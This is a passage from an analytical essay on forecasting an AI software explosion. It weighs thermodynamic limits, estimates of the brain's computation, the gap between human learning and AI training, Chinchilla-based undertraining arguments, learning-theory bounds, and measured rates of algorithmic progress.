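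One commenter on the contest objected to comparing synaptic operations with FLOP. A chip's FLOP rate measures how many multiplications a user can get from it, but nobody can use a brain's synaptic operations that way. A person needs several minutes to multiply two long decimal numbers, which the commenter put at less than 0.008 FLOP per second. At 20 watts, that is less than 0.0004 FLOP per joule, which makes present chips more than 16 OOMs more energy-efficient than the brain by this measure. The figure is correct, but it doesn't show whether chips or brains are better at research.

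Other readers questioned whether energy would hold back an explosion. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* expected the first step to be algorithms as capable as the brain's, running on whatever hardware is available. A reply to *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) said that electricity costs would be tolerable even for an AI server that used 1,000 times as much power as the brain. Such a server would draw about 20 kilowatts, which costs two dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

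### Why algorithms escape these limits

In his later post, Cannell writes the intelligence that an AI can reach as, in part, a product of three factors:

ability per FLOP × FLOP per joule × joules

Landauer's bound caps the second factor, but better software raises the first. No known law of thermodynamics determines how many operations it takes to learn chemistry or to find a better training method. Cannell says that most of the uncertainty about a sudden explosion lies in software. He expects little room for improvement there, because evolution and human researchers have arrived at similar solutions, but he calls that argument "softer and less quantitative", and it doesn't depend on Landauer's bound.

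People have made the opposite inference too. Yudkowsky, whom Cannell was answering, estimated that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, and in the same passage said he was confident that its software is less than 1% efficient. The first claim gives little support to the second, because energy-inefficient neurons can run an excellent algorithm. Davidson was more cautious on LessWrong. He found room for 6 OOMs of improvement over the brain in energy efficiency, and remarked that the 14 OOMs he had calculated for learning efficiency were only about twice as many. This is an analogy between two technologies, one of which has a physical limit, and the table above shows how uncertain the 6 OOMs are.

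A physical limit on software would have to start from the learning task and show how many bits any learner must erase. Physicists have begun to do this for very small tasks. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) applies Landauer's principle to fitting a straight line through the origin, a model with one adjustable number. The number of data points contributes most to the minimum energy, whether the computer solves the problem exactly or approaches the answer in small steps, as neural networks do. A method that needed fewer data points would have a lower minimum, so this limit depends on the algorithm. *Thermodynamics of classifiers* (2026) is closer to what a modeller wants. It proves that a program that sorts inputs into classes does no better than guessing at zero thermodynamic cost, and that its error rate can fall only as that cost rises. Nobody has a result of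 this kind for a task as complicated as AI research.

A limit in FLOP can be misleading, as one proposed machine shows. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) describes hardware that would use random thermal motion to imitate a small neural network for recognising handwritten digits. For each digit, the network performs 26,432 multiplications, each followed by an addition. At ten erasures per FLOP, Landauer's bound for those operations is about 4 × 10^5 kT. The paper estimates that its machine, which nobody has built, would need on the order of 10^5 kT, somewhat less than that bound and more than 10 million times less than present digital chips. This would not violate any physical law, because the machine would never carry out the multiplications.

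Davidson and Houlden's upper end of 16 OOMs, read as downward improvement, would mean training ASARA with 10^12 FLOP. Simple counting rules this out if ASARA has to learn from scratch as much as the brain stores, which Cannell estimates at about 10^15 bits. A system must write down everything it learns, and 10^12 operations on 8-bit numbers can write at most 8 × 10^12 bits. But ASARA may need far less memory than a brain. GPT-3's parameters hold only about 10^12 bits by Cannell's count. The upward reading of the 16 OOMs passes this test easily.

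### Where energy does set the limit

The two laws matter when a forecast concerns ability per joule, for instance how clever a robot could be on 20 watts of battery power. Better software and better chips both raise ability per joule, but the gains from chips have a ceiling. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that such comparisons mean something only if the system's boundary, the running time and the uses of energy counted are stated for both sides. A figure for a human brain that leaves out 30 years of learning should not be compared with a figure for an AI that includes its training. On Davidson's numbers, a brain uses about 5,000 kilowatt-hours in those 30 years. Training ASARA with 10^28 FLOP would take about 280 million kilowatt-hours on chips of early 2025. At his Landauer limit, the same training would take 93 kilowatt-hours, roughly the capacity of a large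 electric car's battery.

Energy also limits the total amount of computation, which limits any explosion in which AI improves and multiplies its own hardware. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software work first, then chip technology, then chip production. Landauer's bound starts to matter in the second stage, where it sets the ceiling of 6.5 OOMs unless reversible computing works. In the third stage, the energy supply also matters.

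Forethought's 5 OOMs for chip production on Earth are an estimate of how far the energy supply for chips could grow. Data centres use 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10 to 20% of that, so AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3%. Their share could rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could then multiply the economy's total energy capture by about 3,000. The electricity that chips use ends up as heat, and *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) warns that waste heat grows in proportion to the scale and speed of computation. The Sun's total output is about 4 × 10^26 watts, which at 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule would support about 10^46 FLOP per second. Irreversible 8-bit computers that release their heat at earthly temperatures can't exceed that figure by much, however they are arranged around the Sun.

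## Compare AI training with human learning

Human learning gives modellers a benchmark for AI training, whereas thermodynamics sets no useful limit on learning. Davidson and Houlden put the gap between human learning and AI training at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, but this figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's computation and a guess about ASARA's training.

### How much computation a brain performs

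Brains don't do arithmetic on stored numbers, so nobody can count their FLOP directly. The usual figure of 10^15 FLOP per second comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He asked what rate would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task that a brain can do. His shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) compares this to planning a brick bridge by studying an existing one. If the existing bridge uses 100,000 bricks, then that many are enough, but a better design might need fewer.

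Carlsmith relies most on a count of the signals between neurons. A brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he assumes that a neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so the brain's synapses carry a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. A simple model of one signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thinks the computation needed to model the changes that store what a person learns plausibly fits within the same range, but he calls those changes a significant source of uncertainty.

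His other methods give a wider spread:

| Method | Calculation | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between cells | Signals per second × FLOP per signal | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, simple model | Edge and motion detection, scaled up to the whole brain | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, neural networks | Networks that predict the retina's output, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex | An image classifier, scaled up | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
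| Energy | Landauer's bound at 20 watts | At most 10^19 to 10^21 |
| Communication | Signal traffic compared with that of supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The scaling factors are rough. Carlsmith multiplies his retina estimates by between a thousand and a million to cover the whole brain, depending on whether he compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. He calls some of his inputs for the visual cortex "very made-up". The energy row applies only if the brain's operations resemble ordinary FLOP, which they may not. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10^21.

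Later work has not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, also starts from 10^15 and adds one to two OOMs to estimate the computation AI will need for the hardest tasks, with two OOMs of uncertainty either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives 10^16 as its preferred estimate and reports a range of 10^15 to 10^17 in the literature. Much of this work borrows from Carlsmith, so its agreement with him is only weak evidence for his estimate.

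Estimates for simulating a brain are higher. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts simulating a mouse neuron at 0.3 to 4 million FLOP per second, depending on the detail of the model. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take 3 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists older estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 for three levels of detail. Carlsmith's range suits this comparison better because a simulation reproduces biological processes that a program might not need for the same tasks.

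### From seconds to a lifetime, and from a lifetime to ASARA

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second, a person has used about 10^24 FLOP by age 30. Carlsmith's range gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

The figures for AI are assumptions about a system that doesn't exist yet. Davidson and Houlden call their own comparison, with 10^28 FLOP for ASARA, "a very toy calculation". Forethought extrapolated its 10^29 from the growth in training computation between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, which was about 10,000-fold, from roughly 2 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Another increase of that size gives 10^29 for GPT-6. OpenAI has since released models called GPT-6, but the name doesn't indicate how much computation went into them.

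The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch finds that the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a company would reach 10^28 FLOP about two years after Grok 4 and 10^29 FLOP a little over three years after. An ASARA that arrived earlier would probably have used less computation, so its gap to human learning would be smaller.

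The table gives the gap in OOMs for several values of both numbers:

| Training of ASARA | Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^15 | 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10^29 FLOP | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The middle row is Davidson and Houlden's range of 2 to 6 OOMs. That range accounts only for uncertainty about the brain, not about ASARA. If ASARA's training is uncertain by one OOM either way, the extremes are 1 and 7. But both errors are unlikely to be at their worst in the same direction. If they are independent, errors of two OOMs and one OOM combine to √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2, so the original width is about right. The midpoint is more sensitive to the assumed size of the training run, moving by one OOM with each tenfold change.

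The gap could also be smaller than 2 OOMs. If matching a brain takes 10^19 FLOP per second, a lifetime amounts to 10^28 FLOP and the gap disappears. Carlsmith thinks such high requirements are unlikely but does not rule them out. In that case, the brain might also do much work that a good program could skip, which would leave more room to improve on the brain's efficiency. A modeller who draws the two parts of the range independently ignores this connection.

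MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write that language models seem to learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans. Their footnote derives this figure from the same two assumptions, 10^24 FLOP for a human life and 10^29 for a GPT-6 as capable as a person, so it is not a finding about existing models. The figure is the 5 in the bottom row of the table written as 10^5, so it can't be used as separate evidence for that row.

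### What the comparison leaves out

The 10^24 FLOP figure counts only computation after birth. By then, evolution has shaped the brain's structure and learning rules over hundreds of millions of years, while an AI company starts training with random numbers. But what a child inherits has to fit into the genome, which Davidson and Houlden put at no more than about 10^9 bits. That is far too little to specify each of the brain's 10^14 synapses, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience. The inheritance is more like the program that a company writes before training begins, so it is reasonable to count the work of producing it as research and leave it out of the training run. The brain is then evidence only that an efficient learning program exists. ASARA would still have to find one, and evolution's long search is no evidence that this would take little effort.

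Culture complicates the comparison less, because humans and AI models both learn from it. A student learns from textbooks that condense centuries of work, and a language model trains on the same books. But a model trained on most of the internet learns far more than one student, including law, medicine and dozens of languages along with AI research. At 10^24 FLOP each, educating a thousand human specialists takes 10^27 FLOP, which would cut the gap to one OOM if a company wanted all their knowledge in one system. For a software explosion, only ability at AI research matters, so computation spent on unrelated subjects is waste that better software could remove. If the gap includes that waste, adding a separate gain from more relevant data would count it twice.

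The comparison also omits the computation needed to do a task after training. Davidson and Houlden assume that ASARA matches a human expert per unit of computation at run time. But developers can trade training computation for run-time computation, as they did with reasoning models. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment with a simple board game in which ten times more training computation cut the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15. A company could make the reverse trade by training ASARA with a tenth of the computation and using more on each problem at run time. The training gap would then shrink by one OOM without any improvement in software.

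### Whether the brain is undertrained

Davidson and Houlden also give a calculation for one of their arguments that AI could learn more efficiently than the brain. They say the brain is severely undertrained, meaning it has far too little experience for its size, and that the right balance between the two could save 4 to 5 orders of magnitude of computation.

The argument borrows a formula from the Chinchilla study of 2022, in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best division of computation between a larger model and more text. For a model with N parameters (its adjustable numbers) trained on D tokens (words or pieces of words), their fitted formula is

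L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the average error in predicting the next token. The constant 1.69 is the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks with more training data. Training takes about 6ND FLOP.

Davidson and Houlden treat each of the brain's 10^14 synapses as a parameter and each second of 30 years as one data point, which makes 10^9. The calculation then runs as follows:

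1. The size term is 406.4/(10^14)^0.34, or 0.007. The data term is 410.7/(10^9)^0.28, or 1.240. The error L is 2.94, and nearly all of the avoidable part comes from lack of data.
2. Training at this size takes 6 × 10^14 × 10^9, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the usual figure for a human life.
3. The cheapest model with the same error is the one for which 0.34 times the size term equals 0.28 times the data term. The two terms must still add up to 1.247, so they are 0.563 and 0.684.
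4. Solving for N and D gives 250 million parameters and 8.4 billion tokens. Training takes 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

The saving is a factor of about 47,000, or 4.7 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden report 4.5 OOMs, based on code by Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at Epoch AI.

Step 4 has an implication that they don't discuss. If the formula applied to brains, a model with 250 million parameters trained on about 8 billion tokens would be as capable as a human adult. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and took about 150 times as much computation to train, yet it wrote mostly incoherent text. At least one premise must therefore be false.

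The problem most likely comes from using constants from text models. According to the formula, any model that has read only a billion tokens predicts text badly, however large it is. That is plausible for language models like those Hoffmann and colleagues trained. But a person with a billion seconds of experience can do AI research, so the brain must learn much more from each data point than those models do. Its learning curve has different constants, which nobody has measured, and the brain might gain a lot from further data or very little. Both inputs also lie outside the range of the experiments, whose models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and read between 5 and 500 billion tokens. Davidson and Houlden warn that the brain's best balance may be completely different, but they still use 100,000 as the top of their range for this factor, even though only the Chinchilla calculation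 supports a number that high.

Counting one data point per second is just as doubtful. The optic nerve alone has about a million fibres. On the other hand, successive moments of experience are much alike, so the useful number may be far below the raw flow of signals. The table repeats the calculation with more data points per second:

| Data points per second | Cheapest equivalent model | FLOP to train it | Saving against 6ND | Saving against 10^24 FLOP |
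|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 million parameters | 1.3 × 10^19 | 4.7 OOMs | 4.9 OOMs |
| 10 | 1.7 billion | 8 × 10^20 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 11 billion | 5 × 10^22 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 68 billion | 3 × 10^24 | 2.3 | None |

The last two columns diverge because 6ND grows with the number of data points, while the estimate of the brain's computation stays the same. At 1,000 data points per second, 6ND is 6 × 10^26 FLOP, 600 times the usual figure for a lifetime, and the saving disappears when measured against that usual figure. A modeller can therefore get any saving from 5 OOMs to zero by changing the convention for what counts as one data point.

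Even the saving of 4.7 OOMs is a downward factor, because the model that uses less computation only matches the original. The upward factor is how much more computation the undertrained brain would need to match a well-balanced model that used the same 6 × 10^23 FLOP. According to the formula, that model would have about 33 billion parameters, read 3 trillion tokens and reach an error of 1.93. If the brain gained synapses but no further experience, it could never reach that error, because its data term would keep the error at 2.93 or higher. If synapses and experience grew in proportion, it would need about 5 OOMs more computation. The upward factor is therefore either infinite or close to the downward one, depending on whether the modeller lets experience grow too.

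The qualitative claim still holds. People die before they run out of things to learn, and a machine with the same learning ability could keep learning from thousands of years' worth of experience. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training a brain ideally would take roughly 10,000 times more data than a person sees in a lifetime. But for a skill such as choosing the right experiment in AI research, 300,000 years of useful examples do not exist, so ASARA would have to generate them.

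### How much data people and models need

Comparing how much data AI and humans learn from avoids having to count a brain's FLOP. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, asks researchers to train language models on no more words than a child hears. In an account posted in 2025, its organisers, Warstadt and colleagues, wrote that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically get 1,000 to 10,000 times more and still do worse than people on many tests. The best entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. Much of the extra text is therefore unnecessary for the grammar and comprehension tested in the competition, although it may be needed for the facts and skills that large models also acquire.

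The human advantage of 3 to 4 OOMs in words is similar to the 4-OOM gap in computation, but doesn't confirm it. A child also sees, touches and talks with people who respond, and the word count includes none of this. Data and computation can also substitute for each other. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. They repeated the text, enlarged the models, limited memorisation and averaged the predictions of several models. Together, these changes matched the performance of a standard method that used about five times as much text, but they made training less efficient in FLOP. A modeller therefore can't use the ratio of words directly as a limit on training computation.

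### Whether any learner could do much better than the brain

Cannell thinks software has little room to improve because evolution and AI researchers have found similar solutions. He considers the brain close to the best possible learner, measured by how much its predictions improve per bit of sensory data and per unit of computation. He counts both because almost any learner can manage with fewer examples if it computes more. He argues that separate lines of animals evolved the same general-purpose design, and that the human brain is a primate brain enlarged about four times with small changes for language.

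A critic answered that Cannell had shown efficiency mainly in properties such as energy use, where one would expect it because evolution had refined them for a very long time. By the same measures a rat's brain would look nearly optimal too, yet humans can do far more than rats. Cannell attributes the difference to brain size, language and culture. If he is right, language brought an enormous gain that no measurement of a rat's neurons would have predicted, and he gives no strong reason to think it was the last such gain. His evidence for convergence also leaves open that brains and AI systems may share a design that is not the best possible, because animals evolved under similar constraints and AI researchers took ideas from neuroscience.

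Davidson and Houlden list several constraints that a computer program would escape:

- Signals in the brain travel slowly, and distant regions have to wait for each other.
- A synapse changes according to what happens near it. Standard AI training calculates how every parameter in the network contributed to the final error and adjusts them all.
- The brain cannot share weights, that is, use one set of learned connections in many places. An image network can learn to detect an edge once and apply the result everywhere, but each patch of visual cortex has to learn it separately.
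- The genome limits how long the brain's learning program can be, and AI could write a far longer one.

Carlsmith adds that the brain faced limits on volume and energy, and that evolution could not restart the design from scratch. But the brain's tissue and learning rules evolved together, while ASARA has to use existing chips, which have their own constraints, such as on moving data in and out of memory.

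These differences make it unlikely that the brain's learning method is also the best one for a computer, but they don't show how much better the best one is. Present AI systems already share weights, adjust all their parameters together and run on fast hardware. By the usual estimates, they still need thousands of times more computation than a person to learn comparable skills, so avoiding the brain's constraints has evidently not been enough to match its efficiency. To greatly exceed that efficiency, researchers would have to identify what the brain does well and combine it with techniques the brain can't use. That seems possible, but no experiment has yet measured the gain from such a combination.

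### What learning theory can prove

A theorem would settle the matter if it stated the least computation that any learner needs. Learning theory does have lower bounds that apply to every learner. The best known concerns a learner that picks a rule from a fixed set of candidates after seeing labelled examples, when one of the candidates is exactly right. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the set is. It is the largest number of examples that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. To find, with probability 1 − δ, a rule that is wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases, a learner needs in the worst case on the order of

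(d + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples. For rules that add up 1,000 weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, d is about 1,000, so an error rate of 1% takes on the order of 100,000 examples. To apply the formula to AI research, someone would have to specify the set of candidate rules and say what counts as an error, and nobody knows how. The formula also describes the worst case. Real data are much more regular, and learners often succeed with far fewer examples.

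According to the "no free lunch" theorem, all learners do equally well on cases they haven't seen when their performance is averaged over all logically possible worlds. A learner does well only if its built-in assumptions fit the world it is in. How well they could fit depends on what that world is like, so mathematics alone can't determine it.

Counting the bits a learner has to store, as in the earlier check on training ASARA with 10^12 FLOP, gives a bound without such assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that the knowledge needed for AI research could be compressed to 10^10 bits. The minimum is then about 10^9 operations, 19 OOMs below the computation assumed for ASARA. This bound is correct, but it doesn't rule out any value between 6 and 16 OOMs.

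Stronger bounds on computation usually apply to one family of methods. One example is learning to label strings of n bits by whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. A learner that uses only statistical averages over many examples, as standard AI training largely does, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Another program can treat each example as an equation and solve the system with about n examples and n³ steps, or roughly 100 examples and a million steps for n = 100. A proof that current training methods can't learn something efficiently therefore doesn't show that all programs will fail, whereas Davidson and Houlden's effective limit covers all programs. Some hardness results do cover every efficient program, but they typically assume that certain codes are unbreakable, and they concern problems designed to be hard.

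All these bounds are also lower bounds, because they fix what has to be learned and give the least data or computation needed to learn it. An upper bound on capability would state how good at AI research any program could become after training with 10^28 FLOP, and no known theorem provides a useful one.

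## Use the record of algorithmic progress

Researchers have measured how much AI software has improved. If a 2023 method needs a thousandth of the computation that a 2012 method needed for the same result, software in 2012 was at least 3 OOMs from its limit. Past gains also indicate how fast researchers moved software toward that limit.

Past algorithmic gains can't supply an upper bound, because a gain of 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) is compatible with 1 OOM remaining or with 20. A slowdown would be the best evidence of a nearby limit, but researchers would have to measure it very precisely. Suppose that r, the returns to software R&D, falls linearly as software approaches the limit, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, and that researchers have gained 4 OOMs since 2012. Then r has fallen by 29% if 10 OOMs remain and by 17% if 20 remain. Published estimates of r are uncertain by a factor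 of about three, so nobody could tell these two cases apart.

Recent data don't suggest a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. But these measures track what models can do regardless of how much computation they use, so they don't isolate software progress.

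### Computation needed for a fixed result

The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and tested on the same few collections of text. They then took the Chinchilla formula, which predicts a model's error from its parameters N and training tokens D, and let each parameter and each token count for more every year:

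- effective N = N × e^(a × years)
- effective D = D × e^(b × years)

Ho and colleagues fitted a model to the data and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means that algorithmic efficiency rose about 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Growth in computation still contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did.

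This method assumes that every company has equally good software at any given date. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most computation, the formula can attribute the gains to the wrong cause. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that true progress might be up to nine times slower. Epoch AI mentions his criticism in its 2026 review and reports that recalculating the 2024 estimate with newer data gives an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

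A simpler method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less computation, and fit a line through them. Using models released from 2023 to 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, including the effect of improvements made after the main training run. Such estimates can be far off because there are so few models at each level. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used about a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating that one-month gain over a year gives a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million.

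Epoch AI's review found estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author guesses 10-fold for all of training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, and says his answer might change from day to day. He finds the guess hard to explain, because a 10-fold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years after GPT-2, about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. He suggests two explanations: better training data, on which companies now spend billions of dollars, and improvements that save more computation in larger training runs.

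### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested the second explanation in the experiments with small Transformers and LSTMs described earlier. They removed improvements from a modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most improvements saved less than half of the computation. The separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because some partly did the same job.

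The small models therefore offered no sign of a gain in the thousands. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76-fold. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computation. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical figure for notable models in 2023, the total gain was 3,360-fold, which they break down as follows:

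| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 computation |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in OOMs. (Epoch AI's review quotes a total above 20,000, from an earlier version of the paper.) The extrapolation covers more than four OOMs of computation, and the result depends heavily on the slopes of two fitted lines. Even if both lines still matched the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, a 25% smaller difference between the slopes would give a total of 485, and a 25% larger difference would give about 36,000.

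We can't tell from the data used by Ho and colleagues how much of the gain depends on scale. They tried versions of their formula in which the benefit of extra computation differed between designs or changed over time, and these fitted almost as well as the version they chose. Computation grew over time from 2012 to 2023, so a few inventions that help most at large scale look much like a steady stream of small ones in the data.

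The difference matters when hardware is fixed, because if much of the measured progress came from using old inventions in ever larger training runs, that part will stop when computation stops growing. Epoch AI points out that existing models of a software explosion ignore this and may attribute too much of the progress to research effort. Correcting for this mainly lowers r. It has less effect on the distance to limits, because an invention that works best at 10^28 FLOP would fully benefit a company that already has 10^28 FLOP.

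### The price of a fixed score

Companies rarely publish how much computation they use for training, but they do publish prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

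The price of a given score falls fastest when the score is new, by 66% a quarter. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, which is still a 4.7-fold drop per year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors arrive, which would explain the slowdown even if software is not approaching a floor.

Prices depend on much more than software. They also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept smaller profits, and Nils Lehr, a reader of the study, asked how much of the decline came from investors covering companies' losses. These are also prices for answering questions with a finished model, so they can fall even if training gets no cheaper. A company might even spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run.

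Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They found that the price of achieving a fixed score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To exclude changes in profit margins, they looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to costs. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year. They attribute this to algorithms, broadly defined to include training small models on the output of large ones.

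Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of achieving the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold, so a modeller could obtain almost any rate between these by choosing the difficulty. Companies achieved many of the new high scores by spending more on each answer. When they held the cost of running the benchmark fixed, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores rose about half as fast, which is closer to what a company with a fixed stock of chips would experience.

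| Estimate | What falls | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Main training computation for a given error | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, experiments, 2012–2023 | The same, extrapolated from small models | 2.1-fold |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, 2023–2025 | Training computation for a given ability | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | All training computation for a given ability | 10-fold |
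| Gundlach and colleagues, prices, 2024–2025 | Price of a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| The same, adjusted for hardware and margins | Computation to run a model with a given score | 3-fold |
| Roodman and Bye, last five years | Price of a given score | 13-fold |

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports an even lower figure, 1.6-fold a year, for progress with data and model size held fixed. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. But even among those for training computation, the two rates for reaching a given ability are roughly 4 to 20 times the older rate for reaching a given error. Tadepalli, who needed such a rate for his own model, also found that sources disagree by an order of magnitude.

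Agreement between estimates can be just as misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months from three sources. The first is the 2024 estimate for training computation, the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third is for the adjusted price of running models. Training computation and the price of running models need not fall at the same speed, so agreement between them would be a coincidence.

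### Whether a gain of 10 OOMs is implausible

Davidson and Houlden doubted the top of their range because 10 OOMs would far exceed the largest well-supported gain they knew of, the 2 OOMs at the level of GPT-2. The 2 OOM figure is out of date. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or almost 3 OOMs. This newer figure appears in a footnote without a source, so it deserves less weight than the studies above.

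The record is also too short to contain a 10-OOM gain. The 2 OOMs came in three years. At 3-fold a year, 10 OOMs would take 21 years, and the current era of AI began only in 2012. Data for any one level of ability cover even less time, because researchers stop working on old levels once better models exist. A sceptic would therefore find no 10-OOM gain in the record whether the limit was 3 or 30 OOMs away.

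Finnveden's objection that the 2 OOMs are a downward gain can now be put in numbers. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to each design, where L is the error and C is the training computation in FLOP:

- LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067
- Transformer without later refinements: L = 1.9 + 74.9/C^0.089

The Transformer's gain over the LSTM is larger when measured upward than downward. An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would have an error of 3.21. The Transformer could match that with about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, a downward gain of about 230, or 2.4 OOMs. If the Transformer used the full 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its error would be 2.71, and an LSTM would need about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, an upward gain of about 1,400, or 3.1 OOMs.

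Extrapolated to the 10^28 FLOP assumed for ASARA, the curves give an upward gain of about 5 OOMs from this single design change. That estimate is unreliable because the experiments stopped below 10^18 FLOP. It does show that a few designs whose advantage grows with scale could be enough for 10 OOMs of upward room, without an endless series of inventions, if anyone can find them.

The sceptical argument still has some force. Where researchers have trained old and new methods to the same level of performance, the gains are modest, including the 29-fold advantage of Transformers over LSTMs in the experiments and the 44-fold gain in image recognition between 2012 and 2019 that Ho and colleagues cite. Every larger figure for training efficiency, apart from the unsourced 700, depends on a statistical model or an extrapolation. A gain of 10 OOMs is far larger than any observed, but the data cover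 too little time to make it implausible.

### Long-run gains elsewhere

Finnveden pointed to transistors, whose cost fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, though he admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked. Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than what evolution had produced, and by his estimate chips still perform fewer operations per joule than the brain. The fall in transistor cost is therefore weak evidence of how far a technology can improve once it has overtaken biology.

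Other price records show very different declines. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes a chart by Epoch AI in which the price of computing falls by a factor of hundreds of billions, or more than 11 OOMs, in the 60 years from 1940. Lithium batteries became about 100 times cheaper, or 2 OOMs, between 1991 and 2024.

Algorithms outside AI are a closer comparison, and Ho and colleagues summarise several studies of them. Better algorithms made programs for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. Another study found only a 9-fold gain from about 2001 to 2020, so extrapolating the earlier trend would have greatly overestimated later progress. A survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found that 30 to 43% improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size, while many others hardly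 improved at all.

### Technologies with a known limit

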